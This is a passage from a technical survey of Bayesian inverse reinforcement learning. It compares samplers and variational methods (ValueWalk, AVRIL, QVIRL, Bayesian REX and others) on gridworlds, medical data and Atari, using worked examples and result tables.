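The method uses kernel density estimation, which judges how probable something is by counting observations nearby and giving closer ones more weight. For a demonstrated action a in state s, the estimate is

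P(s, a | R) ≈ Σⱼ K((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ)) × K′(R, Rⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(R, Rⱼ)

The sum runs over the training data. K is large when a training example has a similar state and action, and K′ is large when its reward is similar to the candidate R. For example, the estimator scores a carpet reward of −5 mostly by how often robots with carpet rewards of about −4 or −6 went west at C3. With 100 demonstrated moves and 10,000 training moves, each proposal needs a million comparisons, however hard the control problem is.

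This approach still needs tasks that have already been solved. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues trained an optimal policy for every training reward, so the planning happened before the sampling rather than during it. They also prove that, as both datasets grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, but only if the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards sufficiently well.

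Covering that space quickly becomes impossible as the number of weights grows. With ten values per weight, two weights require 100 training rewards and 25 weights require 10²⁵. Mandyam and colleagues used three training rewards on a 5 × 5 grid with one reward per square. The posterior mean still led to the correct corner, but it assigned wrong rewards to some other squares. They attribute these errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 independent numbers.

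A more specific reason may be that the formula uses Gaussian kernels and Euclidean distance, so a candidate reward affects the likelihood only through its relative closeness to the training rewards. With three training rewards, the likelihood can vary in at most two of the 25 directions, and only the prior constrains the other 23.

Mandyam and colleagues therefore switched to rewards with few weights. On a 10 × 10 grid they inferred two weights, one for each coordinate. In the sepsis simulator, a neural network compressed the treatment and the 46 numbers describing each state into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated samples, the policies from their posterior did at least as well as those from a variational method. Mandyam and colleagues call these state spaces high-dimensional, while Bajgar and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that the method can only address very small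 problems. Both descriptions are fair, because the reward had only three dimensions even though the states had 46.

### From Q-values back to rewards

Bajgar and colleagues took a different approach in their 2024 paper. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and then works out which reward they imply. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

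Given R, this equation is hard to solve because the unknown Q appears on both sides, once inside a maximum. That is why value iteration needs many passes. Given Q, the only unknown is R, and it takes one subtraction to isolate it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Optimal Q-values and expected reward functions correspond one to one, so a sampler can propose Q-values instead of rewards and recover each reward with the inverse Bellman step. It computes the likelihood directly from the proposed Q-values and evaluates the prior at the recovered reward.

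On the robot's floor the reward depends only on the square, so the sampler can propose one value V for each square, the largest Q-value there. If it proposes −1 for the carpet and 10 for the dock, the carpet's best neighbour, the carpet's reward is −1 − 0.9 × 10 = −10. If it proposes 6.56 for C3 and 7.29 for B3, C3's best neighbour, the reward of C3 is 6.56 − 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 0. Recovering all the rewards takes one pass over the floor, whether the reward is carpet-averse or carpet-seeking. Value iteration needed 66 passes for the carpet-seeking reward.

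The prior must be corrected when sampling values, because the same change in value can change the reward by different amounts. If the robot leaves the carpet for the dock, the carpet's reward is V − 9, so raising V by 1 raises the reward by 1. If it stays on the carpet forever, the reward is V − 0.9V = 0.1V, so raising V by 1 raises the reward by only 0.1. The prior over values is therefore the prior over rewards multiplied by the rate at which reward changes with value. With many states, this rate becomes a determinant, det(I − γP̄), where P̄ gives the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the best policy. The sampler can store the determinant until the best policy changes. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the correction made no significant difference to the samples in practice.

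The inverse step also makes it easy to compute the gradient, the direction in which the posterior rises fastest. ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a ball rolling from the current sample over a landscape where more probable regions are lower, then proposes the point the ball reaches after a while. These proposals can be far from the current sample and still have a good chance of acceptance.

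To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk a Hamiltonian version. They measured the seconds needed per effective sample, which is the time it takes to gain as much information as one independent draw would provide:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
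| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and sampling values instead of rewards gave a further 24-fold speedup. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. On the nine-state grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two posteriors, so the speedup did not come from a loss of accuracy. PolicyWalk's time per effective sample rose 27-fold when the number of states quadrupled. If that growth continued, one effective sample at 1,000 states would take about seven hours. This is another reason to doubt that the 2007 experiments explored the posterior thoroughly at that size.

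ValueWalk limits how the reward can be described, because the number of sampled values has to match the number of rewards. If the floor's reward has only two weights, for dock and carpet, almost any nine values the sampler proposes will imply rewards that no pair of weights can produce. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly used PolicyWalk for a structured environment and ValueWalk for one with a separate random reward in every state. It restarted the sampler after each new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples.

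Continuous states require more approximations. A table can't hold a Q-value for every position of a lunar lander, so ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. It recovers rewards only at chosen points, and another model has to estimate them elsewhere. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on two balancing and swinging tasks and on Lunar Lander. It had no model of the environment in these experiments, so it replaced the average over possible next states with the single next state recorded in the demonstration. ValueWalk came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than a variational method, but it took 2 to 19 hours, compared with one to five minutes for the variational method.

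### Several demonstrators and several processors

All of these samplers assume that one reward explains all the demonstrations. If half the people like the carpet and half avoid it, the result can be an average that fits neither group. A nonparametric model infers the number of reward functions from the data. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses one to divide demonstrations into parts, each with a simple reward interpreted as a subgoal.

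Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, group whole trajectories instead. Gibbs sampling updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Each sweep of their sampler does two things:

1. It assigns every trajectory to a group. An existing group is more likely if it has many members and its reward explains the trajectory well. There is always some probability of opening a new group with a new reward.
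2. It proposes a small random change to each group's reward weights and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis rule, using the trajectories in that group.

Planning still takes most of the computation. Katupilla and Lakshminath tested the sampler on a 10 × 10 grid with four actions and 16 yes-or-no features, where each planning call made 100 passes over the 400 Q-values, or 40,000 updates. They simulated ten trajectories from each of two kinds of demonstrator. In 500 sweeps, which took 134 seconds on one processor, the sampler found two groups and assigned all 20 trajectories correctly. With a third kind of demonstrator, it still found the right number of groups but got many assignments wrong because some demonstrators behaved too similarly.

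To speed this up, they divided the trajectories among several workers. Each worker runs a sweep on its own share, and the program then merges the results. Accuracy here is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one:

| Workers | Seconds for 100 sweeps | Speed-up | Grouping accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
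| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The fastest setting ran nearly five times faster but lost most of the grouping. The workers change their copies of each reward independently, and the merging step combines two copies only if their weights agree to within a millionth, so small differences split one group into many. With 16 workers, the program ended up with 16 to 18 groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest letting one process update all the weights while the workers handle only the assignments, but they have not tested this.

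They also argue that the inferred rewards stayed accurate, since the error in the weights hardly changed with the number of workers, but that error was large. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the distance between the true and inferred weights ranged from 1.15 to 1.37, compared with 1.41 for two unrelated vectors at right angles. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so these rewards may still be useful, but the distances don't show that the sampler recovered the true ones. The usable gain in this experiment was the factor of 2.76 with two workers, and part of that came from sharing the program's compilation time.

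### Why more dimensions still slow the chain

The largest problems in these tests were as follows:

| Method | Largest state space | Numbers sampled |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 1,000 states | 1,000 rewards |
| Kernel density estimation | 100 grid squares, or continuous states of 46 numbers | 25 rewards on a smaller grid, 3 weights for sepsis |
| ValueWalk | 144 grid squares, or continuous Lunar Lander states | 144 values, or the weights of a small network |
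| Parallel Gibbs sampling | 100 states | 16 weights per group |

Even when scoring a proposal takes little compute, the number of proposals needed grows with the number of unknowns. Suppose a chain is at the peak of the posterior and changes every reward a little, and each change alone multiplies the score by 0.9. The chance of acceptance is 0.81 with two rewards, but 0.9¹⁴⁴, or about one in four million, with 144. The chain therefore has to take smaller steps, and since a random walk often doubles back, halving the step size means about four times as many steps to cover the same distance. Changing one reward at a time, as PolicyWalk can, keeps the acceptance rate up, but then it takes at least 144 proposals to change every reward once.

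Dependence between rewards makes this worse. In ValueWalk's nine-state test, the goal's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too, because the expert might have been heading to the goal to escape them. The probable rewards therefore lie in a narrow, slanted region. A chain has to take steps short enough to stay within the region's width, so it needs many steps to travel the region's length.

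Separate peaks are another obstacle, since small steps rarely cross the improbable region between them. In a trial with two kinds of demonstrator, Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler still had three groups after 300 sweeps, and changing its proposal size mostly did not change the grouping. They conclude that the chain needed more sweeps to leave an intermediate peak.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reduces the doubling back, but each proposal requires many gradient calculations, which take more computation as the model and dataset grow. For Lunar Lander, ValueWalk used a network with two layers of 24 units, or about 900 weights given the eight inputs and four outputs. The baselines used two layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 weights. A network that takes screen images as input usually needs many more.

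## Fitting the posterior by optimisation instead of sampling

A network that takes screen images as input has too many weights for a Markov chain to explore in a reasonable time. Variational inference instead uses optimisation to find the member of a family of simple distributions, such as all Gaussians, that is closest to the posterior. Gradient descent can do this search, so the tools that train ordinary neural networks can also fit a distribution over rewards. The result can only be as accurate as the chosen family allows.

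### The variational objective

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the fitted distribution q from the posterior. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains P(D). But P(D) is the same for every q, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising

F(q) = average of log P(D | R) over rewards drawn from q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The average is higher when q fits the data better, and the KL term penalises q for moving away from the prior. F is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log P(D). The gap between them is the KL divergence of q from the posterior.

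Suppose the dock's reward is known to be 10 and the carpet's reward c has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The only evidence is the western verdict from the comparison of routes, with β = 0.2, so the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(0.2c)). Three candidates for q score as follows:

| Mean and standard deviation of q | Fit to the data | Divergence from the prior | F |
|---|---|---|---|
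| 0 and 10 (the prior) | −1.07 | 0 | −1.07 |
| −10 and 1 | −0.13 | 2.31 | −2.44 |
| −6.0 and 7.9 | −0.47 | 0.23 | −0.70 |

The narrow distribution around −10 explains the verdict best, but one comparison can't justify so much certainty. The last row shows the best Gaussian. P(D) is 0.5 by symmetry, so F cannot exceed log 0.5 = −0.69, and this Gaussian almost reaches that limit. The exact posterior has a mean of −6.1 and a standard deviation of 8.0.

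The fit is this good because the posterior has one peak. The KL divergence heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so if the posterior has two separate peaks, a Gaussian q tends to cover one and miss the other. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises q for putting little probability where the posterior has a lot. It infers only the demonstrator's goal, rather than a whole reward function.

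### AVRIL

With demonstrations, the fit term needs optimal Q-values for every reward drawn from q, and the optimiser needs to know how those Q-values change with the reward. A program could solve each control problem with another network, but it would then have to differentiate through every step of the solution. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which trains two networks together:

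- A reward encoder takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and standard deviation of its reward.
- A Q-network outputs a single Q-value for each action.

Suppose the demonstrator takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and then takes a′. For every such move, the objective adds

log P(a | s) − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior) + λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

P(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability under the Q-network. The term with λ links the two networks by imposing the Bellman equation as a soft constraint, and λ sets its strength. The difference Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) is the reward that the Q-network implies for the move, and q is the density that the encoder gives to that reward. On the robot's floor, if the Q-network gives 8.1 for east at A1 and 9 for east at B1, it implies a reward of 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. If the encoder's density at A1 is concentrated tightly around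 a reward of 3, its density at 0 is very low, so training moves the two networks towards agreement.

AVRIL learns from recorded data alone, which matters in medicine, where nobody can let a half-trained policy treat patients. Chan and van der Schaar used MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care records, to predict whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator, and in a harder version whether they also gave antibiotics. The table gives the share of decisions matched on held-out patients:

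| Method | Ventilator | Ventilator and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Copying actions without a reward | 0.873 | 0.700 |
| Energy-based distribution matching, the strongest rival | 0.882 | 0.716 |
| AVRIL's own policy | 0.891 | 0.754 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.718 |

AVRIL's policy matched the doctors' decisions most often, but a new policy trained on the reward AVRIL had learned lost most of that advantage. In three simulated control tasks, with 1 to 15 demonstrations, AVRIL also reached the demonstrator's level of performance, though not always as quickly as methods built only for imitation.

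These results concern the policy and the average reward, but the main reason to use a Bayesian method is to estimate uncertainty. The only evidence on the uncertainty estimates comes from one 10 × 10 grid, where the reward's standard deviation was low along the demonstrated routes and high elsewhere. That is the right pattern, but Chan and van der Schaar didn't compare the standard deviations with those of a sampled posterior.

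### Why one Q-function makes the posterior too narrow

The posterior for the robot's floor includes rewards with very different Q-values. Going north from C3 is worth 8.10 under the dock-only reward and −0.90 under the carpet-averse reward. AVRIL's Q-network can output only one number for that move, so it implies only one reward for each transition, and the encoder learns to concentrate around that reward. Chan and van der Schaar called the shortcut "theoretically suspect", since a Q-function corresponds to one reward and can't reflect a distribution.

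The width of the fitted posterior depends on λ, which the user picks, whereas the width of a true posterior depends on the evidence. Suppose a transition has an implied reward of 0 and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder's variance σ² appears in only two terms of the objective, which together equal (1 − λ) × log σ − σ²/2 plus a constant. The maximum is at σ² = 1 − λ, so the variance is 0.5 when λ = 0.5 and collapses to zero when λ is 1 or more. Repeating the same demonstration a hundred times doesn't change the variance, because both terms grow by the same factor.

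Bajgar and colleagues (2026) observed this sensitivity in a 3 × 3 grid. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, where samples from the true posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight squares, and with λ = 0.1, the fitted posterior was essentially the prior. They point out that the AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

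The original version also updates only the rewards of states in the demonstrations, which would explain the pattern in the 10 × 10 grid. Updating only those rewards discards evidence about unvisited squares such as the carpet, as does sampling only near the demonstrations.

### Methods built on AVRIL

Later work has applied AVRIL's objective to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses it to learn rewards for them, and *X-KD* (2026) uses it to train a small language model to imitate a larger one. Both discuss the weakness in the objective. *X-KD* explains that the evidence lower bound requires a likelihood conditioned on the reward, but AVRIL's likelihood is not, so the demonstrations affect the reward only indirectly, through the soft constraint.

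*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, pairwise preferences, ratings, and stops, where a supervisor interrupts the behaviour. Each kind has its own likelihood, but all share one reward encoder. The likelihoods for preferences and ratings depend directly on the sampled rewards, so their fit terms are genuinely variational. Demonstrations and stops still go through a single Q-network.

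On three small grids, MAVRL took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for an MCMC method, and its policies were comparable or better. With all four kinds of feedback (demonstrations, preferences, ratings and stops), it scored 95 to 100 on a scale where 100 is the return of a nearly optimal policy. Much of that score came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of samples, the four kinds together scored only 46 to 62 on the grids, and one informative kind or a pair often did better. Combining all four did give some protection against bad data. Corrupting the preferences, ratings or stops reduced the return by at most about 10% on two of the grids, though corrupting the demonstrations reduced it by 50% to 62%.

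The user doesn't have to weight the kinds of feedback against each other, but still has to tune the weights on the prior and on the Bellman constraint. All the feedback was simulated, and the main experiments don't test whether the intervals contain the true reward as often as they should. MAVRL also draws the reward of each step independently, which can badly understate the uncertainty about a policy's return. If the rewards of 32 steps each have a standard deviation of 1, independent draws give their sum a standard deviation of 5.7. But if all 32 steps cross the same carpet and its reward is the only unknown, the sum's standard deviation should be 32.

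*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the penalty for moving away from the prior but replaces the usual fit term with a penalty for violating first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another in this sense if a draw from it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as a draw from the other.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which replaces the single Q-function with a distribution over optimal Q-values. Like their earlier sampler ValueWalk, it works from Q-values back to rewards. One training step works as follows:

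1. For each state and action, an encoder network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a short vector of four numbers. The more similar the embeddings of two actions, the more strongly their Q-values are correlated. Together these define a joint Gaussian over the Q-values.
2. For each next state, an approximation gives the distribution of the largest Q-value there.
3. The inverse Bellman step turns these distributions into a Gaussian over rewards.
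4. The loss combines the probability of the demonstrated actions with the divergence of the reward distribution from the prior, and gradient descent adjusts the encoder.

The covariances are needed because the demonstrations reveal only differences between Q-values, so each value can be very uncertain even when the differences are well known.

**Taking the maximum.** The largest of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method that Clark published in 1961, which finds the mean and variance of the larger of two variables and treats the result as a Gaussian. If the variables have means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and covariance c, then

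ω = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2c) and ν = (m₁ − m₂) / ω

mean of the maximum = m₁Φ(ν) + m₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν)

mean square of the maximum = (m₁² + s₁²)Φ(ν) + (m₂² + s₂²)Φ(−ν) + (m₁ + m₂)ωφ(ν)

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(ν) is the area under it to the left of ν. Suppose that at C3 the Q-value of north has mean 7 and standard deviation 4, the Q-value of west has mean 6 and standard deviation 3, and the two are uncorrelated. Then ω = 5, ν = 0.2, Φ(ν) = 0.579 and φ(ν) = 0.391. The mean of the maximum is 4.05 + 2.52 + 1.96 = 8.53. The mean square is 82.0, so the variance is 82.0 − 8.53² = 9.2 and the standard deviation is 3.0.

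The mean of 8.53 is higher than either action's mean because the robot can choose whichever turns out better. If the covariance were 10, the two Q-values would tend to rise and fall together, so the choice would be worth less and the mean would be 7.48. With more than two actions, the method compares the running maximum with one action at a time. Bajgar and colleagues also tried using the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which here would give a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4. They found that this works well in most cases and recommend it as a starting point for reimplementing the method.

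**Recovering the reward.** The reward for a move has mean (mean of Q) − γ × (mean of V), where V is the maximum at the next state. Its variance is

variance of Q − 2γ × covariance of Q and V + γ² × variance of V

Suppose the Q-value of going east from B3 to C3 has mean 7.7 and standard deviation 3, and its covariance is 9 with the Q-value of north at C3 and 4.5 with that of west. Clark's method weights these covariances by Φ(ν) and Φ(−ν), so the covariance with V is 0.579 × 9 + 0.421 × 4.5 = 7.1. The reward then has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard deviation of 4.1.

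**Scoring the demonstrations.** The probability of an action is now the Boltzmann probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values, which also has no exact formula. QVIRL approximates it by dividing each difference in mean Q-values by √(1 + 3β²v/π²), where v is the variance of that difference. With β = 1 and the Q-values above, v is 25 and the probability of north is 58%. It would be 73% if the Q-values were known to be 7 and 6.

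The evidence lower bound averages the logarithm of the likelihood over q. QVIRL's objective is the same except that it takes the logarithm of the average likelihood, which penalises a wide distribution less. In the carpet example at the start of this section, that change would give a posterior with a mean of about −4.6 and a standard deviation of 9.4, instead of the exact −6.1 and 8.0. Bajgar and colleagues call their objective "similar to" the bound, so the posterior's accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

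### Tests against a sampled posterior

The main experiment used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five moves from a demonstrator with β = 2. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from the posterior for each grid as a reference. Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL two advantages: they adapted it to use the known transition probabilities, and they chose its λ on ten separate grids to match the reference as closely as possible.

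| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log-density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

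Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. AVRIL's intervals did not contain nearly half of the true rewards, and the policy for its mean reward did worse than a random policy. QVIRL came close to ValueWalk on every measure in the table.

The coverage figure is easier to reach than it looks, because the true rewards came from the same Gaussian that the methods used as a prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also cover about 90% of the true rewards. If the prior's standard deviation is 3, its expected log-density is −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's −2.437, because 25 moves give little information about 64 squares. The distance from ValueWalk's posterior and the policy's return are better evidence that QVIRL learned the right things from the demonstrations.

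QVIRL was less accurate about bad outcomes. Bajgar and colleagues also optimised policies for the CVaR at level 0.1 and scored them under ValueWalk's posterior. With QVIRL, optimising for CVaR raised it only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while the return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. The policy optimised for CVaR using ValueWalk's samples reached a CVaR of 62.1.

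Penalising uncertainty about the reward can still improve a robot's decision. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with the goal in the top right corner and a tile of unknown reward just below it. After one demonstration, under QVIRL's mean reward, crossing the tile from the corner beneath it had a Q-value of 8.0, against 5.2 for going around. Subtracting two standard deviations from the reward lowered the value of crossing to 2.7, so a robot using the penalised reward would go around.

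The QVIRL experiments also varied the assumed rationality coefficient, β. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the expert's best actions most accurately when β was set lower than the expert's true value, which means treating the expert as more careless than they were. Underestimating β was generally safer than overestimating it.

### Continuous states and raw pixels

Beyond small grids, Bayes' rule no longer determines how QVIRL balances the data against the prior. QVIRL can't compute the divergence from the prior over every state, so it uses a batch of states, divides the divergence by the batch size and multiplies it by a weight λ that the user has to choose. (In AVRIL, λ weights the Bellman constraint instead.) In an ordinary variational objective, halving the weight on the prior has the same effect as counting every demonstration twice, so λ affects how narrow the posterior is. The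 batch should also include states that the expert never visited, such as those from trial runs of the learned policy, because QVIRL fits the posterior only where it has data.

In Lunar Lander and a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, *IQ-Learn* (2021) and a copying method, and its results varied less between runs. *IQ-Learn* learns a point estimate of the Q-function. The other methods caught up when given 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three on the motorway. In both tasks, training fitted the posterior and also adjusted the prior's scale and smoothness, so the prior was partly fitted to the same data.

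For two Atari games, the input was a stack of four 84 × 84 greyscale images. Each method learned from 20 expert trajectories:

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-likelihood, Pong | Log-likelihood, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |

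QVIRL's scores are within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's, so modelling the uncertainty did not noticeably harm the policy. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on one GPU.

The log-likelihoods measure how well each method predicted the expert's actions in held-out trajectories. QVIRL scores best, partly because only its formula flattens the action probabilities when the Q-values are uncertain. But if the scores are averages per action, as their size suggests, every method in the table does worse than guessing evenly among the six actions these games usually have, which would score −1.79. QVIRL therefore seems overconfident about the expert's actions on Atari. No reference posterior exists for these games, and QVIRL's reward intervals have been tested only in gridworlds.

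The prior also took some design work. Bajgar and colleagues built it from several measures of image similarity, such as matching patches and matching motion, and weighted these measures by hand for each game.

The QVIRL paper describes its method as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to demonstrate training from raw pixels. That claim is reasonable if it refers to inferring rewards from actions and training the whole image network together with the posterior. But QVIRL was not the first method to infer a distribution over rewards from Atari images. Brown and colleagues had already reported learning Atari games from pixel inputs in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an early version of Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX learns from preferences, and it first trains a network to compress the images, then freezes that network and samples only the weights of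 the last layer.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A posterior over Q-values can also help decide which demonstration to request next, because most rules for choosing one require an estimate of how uncertain the best action is. AVRIL has no posterior over Q-values, so to include it in the comparison on the 8 × 8 grids, Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from its reward posterior and solve the control problem for each one, which would be impractical in larger environments.

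On the grids, each method could request up to 30 demonstrations of five moves, each starting from the square expected to reveal most about the reward. QVIRL's policies improved almost as quickly as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's stopped improving after about ten requests. An overconfident posterior is especially harmful here because it makes it harder to identify where another demonstration would help.

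In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one full trajectory, then repeatedly chose one of 100 candidate starting states and requested ten more moves from the expert. Choosing states either to gain information about the reward or to reduce the risk of a large policy loss made it learn substantially faster than choosing them at random. The experiment needed a simulator that could restart from any chosen state. The candidates all came from the expert's own trajectories, so the experiment did not test requests in situations the expert would normally avoid.

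## Fast sampling from preferences with a frozen feature encoding

Brown and colleagues made MCMC fast enough for image inputs in Bayesian REX by freezing every layer of the network except the last, sampling only that layer's weights, and using preference comparisons as the evidence.

The frozen layers are the feature encoding φ, which turns a state s into a vector of k numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, R(s) = w · φ(s), as in the example of the robot's floor, but here the network learns the features from the demonstrations.

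### The algorithm

The inputs are m demonstrations, a set of pairwise preferences among them, a proposal width σ and the number of proposals N. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Train the encoding φ and freeze it.
2. Run every state of every demonstration τ through φ once. Add up the resulting vectors to get the demonstration's feature counts Φ_τ, and store them.
3. Pick a random weight vector w of length 1 and compute its score, which is the prior times the preference likelihood.
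4. Propose new weights by adding a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to each weight, then divide the vector by its length so that it has length 1 again.
5. Compute the proposal's score, and accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis rule.
6. Record the current weights and return to step 4, until the chain has made N proposals.

To compute the preference likelihood in steps 3 and 5, the program calculates each demonstration's return, w · Φ_τ, from the stored counts. Step 4 satisfies the Metropolis requirement that a move and its reverse be equally likely to be proposed, because the probability of proposing a given unit vector depends only on its angle to the current one.

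Suppose there are two features and two demonstrations, with feature counts (2, 0) and (1, 2), and the person prefers the second. With β = 1 and current weights (0.6, 0.8), the returns are 1.2 and 2.2, so the preference has probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The sampler then proposes weights (0.8, 0.6). The returns become 1.6 and 2.0, and the probability drops to 0.599. If the prior assigns both weight vectors the same density, the chain accepts the proposal with probability 0.599 / 0.731 = 0.82. It would always accept the reverse move.

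### Counting the multiplications

Let T be the number of states in each demonstration and |R| the number of computations in one pass through the network. If a proposal could change any weight in the network, scoring it would mean running all mT states through the changed network. N proposals would then take on the order of mTN|R| computations.

With a frozen encoding, those mT passes happen only once. After that, each proposal needs m products w · Φ_τ, each taking k multiplications. The total is on the order of mT|R| + mkN.

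Sampling adds very little computation to encoding the demonstrations once. With m = 12, k = 64 and N = 100,000, the second term (sampling) is 76.8 million multiplications. The layer sizes that Brown and colleagues list imply roughly 5 million multiplications per pass through the network, so if each recording has 2,000 states, the first term (encoding) is about 120 billion. Repeating the passes for every proposal would take 100,000 times as many.

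Freezing also leaves the chain only 64 weights to explore, instead of the roughly 150,000 in the image network.

Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from 66 preferences in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. That is 3 milliseconds per proposal, far longer than 768 multiplications should take, so most of the time was presumably program overhead. They report that standard Bayesian IRL on Atari needs more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning per sample on a TITAN V graphics card. At 10 hours each, 100,000 samples would take about 114 years.

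The five minutes cover only running the chain. They exclude training the encoding and the long reinforcement learning run still needed to turn a chosen reward into a policy. The ten hours are for training a policy from scratch, whereas PolicyWalk would start from the previous policy. Even if that saved a lot of time, Bayesian IRL would still be impractical here.

The linear reward also makes it fast to evaluate a finished policy under every sample. Given an estimate of the policy's expected feature counts, computing its return under all N rewards takes only Nk multiplications.

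### Step size, burn-in and thinning

The default proposal width is σ = 0.005. With 64 weights, the random change has a length of about 0.005 × √64 = 0.04, which turns the weight vector by about 2.3 degrees. For Seaquest, Brown and colleagues used σ = 0.05, which turns it by about 22 degrees. They don't explain the larger step, but it would make sense if the posterior is wide, because a chain with small steps would explore it slowly.

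If the chain accepted every proposal at the default width, the 5,000 burn-in steps would leave the vector almost unrelated to its random start, with an average cosine of about 0.02 between the two. The 20 steps between kept samples would turn it by only about 10 degrees. Neighbouring samples are therefore still similar after thinning, so the 9,750 that remain contain less information than as many independent draws. Whether the chain covers the posterior well enough can't be judged from the settings.

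### The prior on the worst demonstration

Many weight vectors fit the same ranking, and some make poor targets for reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues therefore require the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative return. The prior is constant for weights that meet this condition and zero for all others. If the weights also satisfy the ranking, every demonstration has a non-negative return, which makes the agent less likely to gain by ending the episode early.

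The formula in the paper's appendix contains a misprint. It gives weights w a positive prior only if exp(β w · Φ₁) < 0, where Φ₁ holds the feature counts of the worst demonstration. An exponential is never negative, so the printed condition would exclude every reward. The condition should be w · Φ₁ ≥ 0, as is clear from the accompanying text.

With a linear reward and a weight vector of fixed length, this prior rules out some directions, although Brown and colleagues write that it simply shifts the range of returns. In the two-feature example, the weights (−0.6, 0.8) give returns of −1.2 and 1.0, so the observed preference has a probability of 0.90. These weights fit the preference better than either vector in the acceptance step, but the prior excludes them because they give the worse demonstration a negative return. Half of the vectors on the circle order the two demonstrations correctly,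 and the prior excludes 65% of those.

### When a ranking acts as a hard constraint

In the acceptance step, the returns differed by 1 or less, so the likelihood changed gradually with the weights. Atari recordings contain thousands of states, and their returns can differ by much more. Suppose a reward orders 12 demonstrations correctly and spaces their returns evenly. With β = 1, the likelihood of all 66 preferences depends on the gap between neighbours:

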